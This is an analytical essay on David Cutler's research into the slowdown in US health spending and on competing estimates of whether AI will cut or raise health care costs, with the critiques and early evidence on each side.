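In 2013 Cutler and Nikhil Sahni, later his co-author on AI, published an article in *Health Affairs* on why national health spending had grown so slowly since 2003. They attributed 37 percent of the slowdown to the recession of 2007–09 and 8 percent to falling private coverage and cuts in Medicare's payment rates. They attributed the rest, more than half, to lasting changes such as fewer new drugs and scanning technologies, higher charges for patients and more efficient hospitals. They estimated that if those changes continued, public programs would spend up to $770 billion less over ten years than forecasters expected.

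David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and Christopher Ody disagreed, arguing in 2014 that the weak economy explained most of the slowdown. If so, spending should have caught up as the economy recovered, but it didn't over the next decade.

Cutler returned to the question with Lev Klarnet, a doctoral student at Harvard, in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (2026). They started from a ten-year forecast that Medicare's actuaries made in 2010, just after the Affordable Care Act passed, then corrected it for actual inflation and population growth and extended it to 2024. Under the adjusted forecast, health care would have taken 21.2 percent of the economy in 2024, up from 17.2 percent in 2010, but the actual share was 18.0 percent. Spending was $977 billion, or 15 percent, below the adjusted forecast in 2024, and $6.7 trillion below it over the whole period. Spending per member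 was below forecast in Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance.

Cutler and Klarnet argue that new technology, which economists have usually blamed for rising health spending, affects spending differently as medicine matures. The first treatment for a condition adds a lot of spending because doctors previously had little to offer. Later treatments compete with the first and replace it, so they add less and may even save money. For example, surgeons once replaced hips and knees through a 10- to 12-inch incision, and patients stayed in the hospital for about five days. Surgeons now make much smaller cuts, and by 2024 more than three-quarters of Medicare patients had the operation as outpatients, which costs about 40 percent less.

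Cutler and Klarnet then divided the $977 billion among five causes:

| Cause | Share of the gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in prices | 24% | Hospital and doctors' fees paid by private insurers |
| Cost-saving technology | 21% | Outpatient surgery; drugs that prevent heart attacks |
| Lower demand for care | 11–27% | Fewer scans; insurers' approval rules; high-deductible plans |
| Healthier population | 7% | Fewer emergency admissions |
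| Existing treatments becoming cheaper | 6% | Drugs losing patent protection |

These add up to between 69 and 85 percent of the gap, so 15 to 31 percent remains unexplained. The largest item, slower growth in the hospital prices that private insurers pay, also needs explaining. Those prices had been rising 2.3 percentage points a year faster than general inflation, but after 2010 they rose only 0.5 points faster. Cutler and Klarnet suspect that insurers gained bargaining power, but they do not show it.

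Their best data come from Medicare, so they had to extrapolate to everyone else. For example, they credit outpatient surgery with $92 billion of savings, but only $29 billion of that is in Medicare. For the rest, they assumed that other patients shifted to outpatient surgery at similar rates, then adjusted for the number of operations and the higher prices private insurers pay.

Imaging is a good example of lower demand. In the early 2000s, the number of scans per 1,000 Medicare patients rose by about 80 a year. Growth slowed sharply around 2006 to 2008, as doctors worried more about radiation and false alarms, insurers began to require approval in advance, and digital records made it easier to reuse an old scan. Cutler told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that the slowdown saved $39 billion in 2024. The figure assumes that scanning would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace.

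### Did the law do it?

The $977 billion gap does not measure the effect of the Affordable Care Act. The law reduced the yearly increases in many Medicare prices by about half a percentage point, which added up to 6 percent by 2024. The actuaries had already built these cuts into their 2010 forecast, so the gap excludes what may be the law's clearest saving. Much of the gap has other causes. Scanning slowed before Obama took office. Lipitor, Plavix and other best-selling drugs lost their patents in 2011 and 2012. Congress cut Medicare payments by another 2 percent in a separate budget law. Health spending also slowed in other rich countries, though less than in the United States.

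The law promoted value-based payment, mainly through accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings if their patients cost less than a target. Cutler and Klarnet roughly estimate that such arrangements account for about 4 percent of the gap. The arrangements may also have changed how doctors treat patients outside them, but nobody has measured this.

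The MIT economist Amy Finkelstein, who discussed the paper at Brookings, proposed the sharper test of whether Medicare spending had slowed more in expensive regions (Finkelstein 2026, *Slowdown in Health Care Spending Growth*). Reformers in 2009, including Cutler, had hoped to make doctors in expensive places such as Miami practice more like those in cheap ones such as Minneapolis. Spending had slowed more in the expensive regions, but it had also been growing more slowly there than elsewhere before the national slowdown began. She found no compelling evidence that the spending curve had bent "in the way we were trying to bend it". She did see a hint that policy mattered, and cited research attributing about half of Medicare's own slowdown to changes in what it pays. Policy may also work indirectly, since drug companies have cut research on the kinds of drugs that insurers are most likely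 to exclude from coverage.

Jonathan Skinner of Dartmouth College, the other discussant, found the case for a slowdown persuasive but questioned its size. Skinner (2026) pointed out that the trillion-dollar figure depends on the assumed long-term trend, and that spending had risen unusually fast in the 2000s. A simple calculation shows how much the choice of trend matters. Health care took about 5 percent of the economy in 1960 and 13.5 percent in 2000. A straight line through those points reaches 18.6 percent in 2024, barely above the actual figure, while a constant growth rate gives more than 24 percent. Skinner also noted that the United States devoted a 51 percent larger share of its economy to health care than other rich countries did in both 2000 and 2023.

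Cutler's 2010 forecast looks fairly accurate about the size of the slowdown in health spending. A gap of 15 percent after 14 years means that spending grew a little over one percentage point a year more slowly than the actuaries expected. That is not far from the 1.5 points he predicted, and his forecast was closer than theirs. But he had expected information technology to produce the savings, and in his own accounting sixteen years later, he listed electronic records only as one of several reasons for fewer repeat scans.

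### High-deductible plans and the recent upturn

Some of the savings came from making patients pay more, which Cutler had argued against in his debate with Robin Hanson. A high-deductible plan pays little until the patient has spent a fixed sum that year, often $2,500 or more. The share of privately insured Americans in such plans rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 33 percent in 2025, and people who join them use about 15 percent less care. Cutler and Klarnet estimate that this explains about 5 percent of the gap. Their range of 11 to 27 percent also includes insurers' approval rules, changes in how doctors earn their money, and the decline in scanning, although the interviewer in Brookings' *Why is spending on health care slowing?* (2026) attributed all of it to cost-sharing by patients.

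Cutler told Brookings that the care people give up in high-deductible plans is "almost like random". When the price of a prescription goes from $5 to $10 a month, fewer people pick it up, even if the drug treats a chronic disease and is worth far more than it costs. He told Tradeoffs that the country had taken "a very blunt meat cleaver" to the fat in the system. He and Klarnet think much of the slowdown did no harm and the part due to better technology improved health, but they did not examine the health effects of every cut.

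The $977 billion saving comes to more than $11,000 for a family of four, using the method of the 2007 memo. Few families would recognize it, because it reached them, if at all, through slightly faster wage growth and less strain on the federal budget. Someone whose pay has not risen since 2010 still faces a higher medical bill, and Cutler accepts that people with higher incomes gained more.

The slowdown may also be ending. Spending growth picked up in 2023 and 2024 and stayed high into 2025. Cutler points to the new weight-loss drugs, changes in cancer treatment, and price increases delayed from the years of high inflation, but says the full explanation is not yet known. He worries most about an expensive drug that slows Alzheimer's disease slightly, so that patients live longer and still need constant care. Skinner raised the same possibility, along with cancer treatments made separately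 for each patient. In Cutler and Klarnet's terms, these would be first treatments, the kind that add the most spending. Cutler told Tradeoffs that he likes to think cheaper technology will win out, but admitted this is partly "wishful thinking".

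## How Cutler came to study AI, and what he has found

Cutler doesn't seem to have explained how he came to study AI, but his publications suggest how it happened. In *Where Are the Health Care Entrepreneurs?* (2010), he partly blamed the payment system for health care's slowness to reorganize. He later studied administrative costs. In 2021 he, Nikhil Sahni (his co-author on the 2013 paper about slow spending growth) and others published a report on how to cut these costs by a quarter-trillion dollars. They estimated that administrative costs made up nearly a quarter of all American health spending.

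Much of this work is repetitive and follows rules, so it was an obvious place to try AI. Sahni, then a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, wrote a paper with Cutler and two other McKinsey consultants, George Stein and Rodney Zemmel, on how much money AI could save. They wrote it for a September 2022 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists. It became a working paper in 2023 and a book chapter in 2024.

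### An estimate of $200 billion to $360 billion

*The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2024) estimated that wider use of AI could save the United States $200 billion to $360 billion a year within five years, in 2019 dollars, without lowering quality or making care harder to get. That would be 5 to 10 percent of national health spending. These savings are net of the yearly cost of running the AI.

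They used "AI" mostly to mean programs that learn from examples and programs that process ordinary language. A hospital might use the first kind to predict which patients will soon return and the second to turn a doctor's speech into notes. They left out generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about two months after the conference.

The four of them divided health care into five groups of organizations and split the work of hospitals, physician groups and private insurers into areas such as claims and clinical operations. For each area, they estimated what percentage of the relevant costs AI could save, subtracted the cost of running the AI, and multiplied the result by the amount spent.

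They worked through one area in full, quality and safety in hospitals, which includes AI that warns staff when a patient is getting worse. Hospitals took in $1,192 billion in 2019 and earned $96 billion before interest and taxes, which leaves $1,096 billion of costs. Of that, $508 billion went on medical labor, $338 billion on other medical costs such as supplies and tests, and $250 billion on administration. AI for quality and safety mainly saves labor, so they applied their savings rate to the $508 billion and got savings of $15 billion to $25 billion a year.

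The chapter gives a rate of 2 to 4 percent, which doesn't quite fit. That share of $508 billion is about $10 billion to $20 billion, and reaching $15 billion to $25 billion takes roughly 3 to 5 percent. Rounding could only just explain the gap. The $5 billion difference hardly matters to the total, but the rates matter a great deal, and outsiders can't check them.

Repeating the exercise for each group gives these figures:

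| Group | Costs in 2019 (billions) | Net savings a year (billions) | Administrative share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | $1,096 | $60–120 | 40% |
| Physician groups | $711 | $20–60 | 50% |
| Private insurers | $1,135 | $80–110 | 20% |
| Public insurance programs | $511 | $30–40 | 20% |
| Other care, such as dentists and home health | $817 | $10–30 | 50% |
| Total savings | | $200–360 | 35% |

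About 35 percent of the savings, or $65 billion to $135 billion, would come from administration, and the rest, $130 billion to $235 billion, from medical care. AI would cut a larger proportion of administrative costs (7 to 14 percent) than of medical costs (5 to 8 percent), but the country spends far more on medical care.

Sahni and colleagues estimated the savings for the last two groups by analogy. They assumed that public programs could save about three-quarters as much as private insurers, relative to their costs, and that dentists, home health agencies and the like could save about half as much as physician groups. These two groups account for about a fifth of the total.

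The estimate may also count some savings twice. The costs in the table add up to almost $4.3 trillion, more than the roughly $3.8 trillion the country spent on health in 2019, because most of what insurers spend becomes the income of hospitals, doctors and drug companies. Preventing readmissions, for example, is listed as a use of AI for both hospitals and private insurers, so the savings from preventing a single readmission could be counted for both. The chapter's account of its method doesn't explain how the estimate deals with this overlap.

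### The evidence behind the rates

Cutler and his co-authors say they based the savings rates on their experience with health care organizations, because few experiments had measured what AI does to costs or patients' health. They warn that the evidence for some conclusions is "less analytically rigorous than traditional economics papers". Cutler's early studies of Medicare and of Harvard's health plans were more rigorous. Three of the four authors worked for McKinsey, which advises hospitals and insurers and could profit from interest in AI.

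Their case studies are encouraging but hard to interpret. One private insurer trained a model to find the members most likely to return to the hospital, so its care managers could contact them first. About 70 percent more members connected with a care manager than in earlier efforts, and readmissions in this group fell by about 55 percent. However, the chapter mentions no comparison group, and patients chosen for their unusually high risk often do better later even without help. Another insurer used AI to flag doctors and hospitals for possible fraud and waste, which helped it cut medical costs by about half a percent.

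The estimate also assumes that every organization adopts AI fully. In 2022, most physician groups had barely started, and hospitals were only beginning to move past pilot projects. The estimate leaves out one-time set-up costs, such as hiring specialists and cleaning up data, which the team put at 1.0 to 1.5 times a year's net savings. That is $200 billion to $540 billion nationwide. Replacing old computer systems and getting staff to change how they work would cost extra. AI would still be a good investment if the savings lasted, but at least the first year's savings would go toward paying for it.

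Unlike Cutler's best-known studies, the AI estimate counts only money, which makes AI look worse. Sahni and colleagues also expect AI to improve quality, access and patient satisfaction, but they did not estimate the value of these benefits.

Other writers have since repeated the number with fewer of its conditions. *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, gives it as "up to $360 billion" a year, though it warns that the industry's incentives might hinder savings. The Obama campaign had done something similar with Cutler's 2007 estimate.

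### Would hospitals use AI to save money?

David Chan, a physician and health economist at Stanford, raised this problem in a reply published in the same book, *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"* (2024). He pointed out that, because of fee-for-service payment and weak competition, hospitals and doctors have not usually increased their profits by cutting costs. They will adopt AI if it benefits them and use it in ways that benefit them, so even a highly effective technology may not reduce spending. Chan cited Cutler's own 2010 article, among other work, on what makes health care different.

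Chan cited health information technology as a precedent, because people had also expected it to save money by preventing errors and unnecessary care. Fewer than 5 percent of hospitals had adopted it by 2008, and hospitals adopted it widely only after the federal government paid them to. Cutler knew this history well, having counted on electronic records in his 2007 memo for Obama.

Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that many economists blame the payment system for the slow spread of AI, but say they do not settle that debate. They concentrate on management. They argue that even with the right payment rules, a hospital would have to deal with old software, scattered data and a shortage of people who understand AI. Chan found this argument rather generic, because every industry has old software and trouble hiring, and he saw no explanation of why these problems should hold back health care more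 than other industries.

The chapter itself contains good evidence for Chan's side. According to the chapter, hospitals usually can't justify AI for quality and safety on financial return alone, even though this area is supposed to save $15 billion to $25 billion a year. HealthPartners had the same trouble with its diabetes program.

Another example in the chapter is a regional hospital whose operating rooms looked fully booked but were in use only about 60 percent of the time. An AI scheduling system increased the open time by 30 percent. The hospital had looked into its schedule because it was losing surgeries to competitors, so it would presumably want to fill the open time with more operations. Each operation would then cost the hospital less, but the country's spending on surgery could well go up.

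Private insurers have a reason to spend less, but about 80 percent of their projected savings would come out of medical costs. Hospitals, doctors and drug companies would otherwise receive that money, roughly $64 billion to $88 billion a year, and they can use AI to protect it.

Kocher, Zhao and Duffy go further in *NEJM Catalyst Innovations in Care Delivery*. They expect AI to raise total costs and speed up spending growth in the short to medium term, because fee-for-service is still dominant and a few large firms control many hospital and insurance markets. They also expect patients to get substantially better access and care. They think AI will slow cost growth only if regulators change how the country pays for care.

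The two estimates can both be right, since Cutler's team calculated how much AI could save if everyone used it to save money, while Kocher and colleagues predict how people will use it under present rules. Kocher and colleagues also distinguish between fee-for-service and value-based payment, and one of the chapter's own cases fits this distinction. A physician group with a value-based contract for a chronic disease built a model to predict which patients were likely to be hospitalized, and results from the first version suggested that the model could cut inpatient spending by several percentage points. But value-based payment has spread slowly, and Cutler estimates that it explains only a small part of the recent slowdown in spending.

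If Kocher and colleagues are right that AI will bring both higher spending and better care, the extra spending could still be worthwhile by the standard Cutler set in *Your Money or Your Life*. That would depend on how much it improved health, which neither estimate measures.

### What has happened so far

By late 2026, more than four years after the conference, AI was common in American medicine. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey in which 81 percent of physicians used it. There is less evidence of savings. *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond* (Patel and Singhal, 2026), a McKinsey article, reports that productivity in care delivery fell by about 1 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, while productivity in the broader private economy rose by 2 percent a year. The decline doesn't refute the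 estimate, because the period includes the pandemic and few organizations had AI fully in place. But if savings were going to reach $200 billion a year by 2027, we would expect to see some sign of them by now.

The AI uses that have spread fastest are the ones that fee-for-service payment rewards. *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes an October report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which found that these are mostly administrative, such as billing and claims. They have set off "bot wars", in which hospitals use software to get more out of each claim and insurers use software to pay less. Both sides may process claims faster and still spend more fighting over them. PHTI concluded that AI will probably make American health care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry step in together. It has assessed more than 60 digital health technologies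 and found that efficiency gains do not automatically lower costs.

Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid for the federal government, expects much the same in the short term. He warned in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs, but he thought the later savings would make up for it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

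This complicates the reasoning that seems to have led Cutler to AI, which was that paperwork would be easy to cut because it is repetitive and patients wouldn't miss it. Much of it exists because hospitals and insurers are arguing over money, and making those arguments cheaper may simply lead to more of them.

### AI and the work of doctors

Cutler wrote about what AI means for doctors in a short essay for *JAMA Health Forum* in July 2023. He noted that chatbots could already pass medical licensing exams and offer second opinions, and that in some studies they showed more compassion than physicians. He thought that nobody knew how AI would affect medicine in the end, but that economic theory and the experience of other industries gave some guidance. According to a summary in McKnight's Senior Living, he wrote that AI could be a boon in jobs with a lot of administrative or rote work, but could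 not yet replace the nuance and flexibility of human decisions.

Sahni and colleagues made a similar distinction in the 2024 chapter, using the engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which runs from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that needs no driver anywhere. They put processing insurance claims at level 4 and referrals to specialists at level 3, where the technology leads. They put reading scans at level 2, with a person making the final decision. They expected treatment decisions to reach only about level 1, with AI suggesting options to the doctor and patient.

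Cutler's distinction between routine work and judgment still makes sense, but more of an ordinary doctor's visit now falls on the routine side than he suggested in 2023. In the fall of 2026, McKinsey said that AI could already perform 16 to 22 percent of outpatient care in the United States, according to *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026). The same week, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and physicians objected.

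Doctors may still be better than AI models at deciding what care to leave out. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that AI models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. The figure covers only recommendations, so we can't infer from it what hospitals would spend if doctors used the same models and ignored some of their advice. The higher cost also doesn't prove that the extra tests were useless. But if about a third of medical care is waste, as Cutler has argued, models that cautiously recommend more care are a poor way to remove it. Someone would have to train or instruct the models to consider cost, and a hospital that earns money on each scan has little reason to ask for that.

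### Cutler's race

Cutler returned to the subject in August 2026 with Sahni and three new co-authors. *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the same journal as Kocher's critique.

Three months earlier, Tradeoffs had asked Cutler what it would take for the long slowdown in health spending to continue. His first answer was more treatments that are both cheaper and better. His second was to lower the system's "outrageous administrative costs". He called AI "unbelievably good at substituting for people in routine stuff" and said the country could reduce prices and spending a lot if it could figure out how to use AI for that work. He did not mention the medical savings that make up almost two-thirds of his published estimate.

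In that interview, Cutler described the future as a kind of race between things that will raise spending and things that can lower it, and he counted AI only among those that can lower it. Kocher and colleagues and Oz would, for now, count it among those that raise it. Cutler admitted that his outlook, which included his hopes for AI, involved "some wishful thinking".
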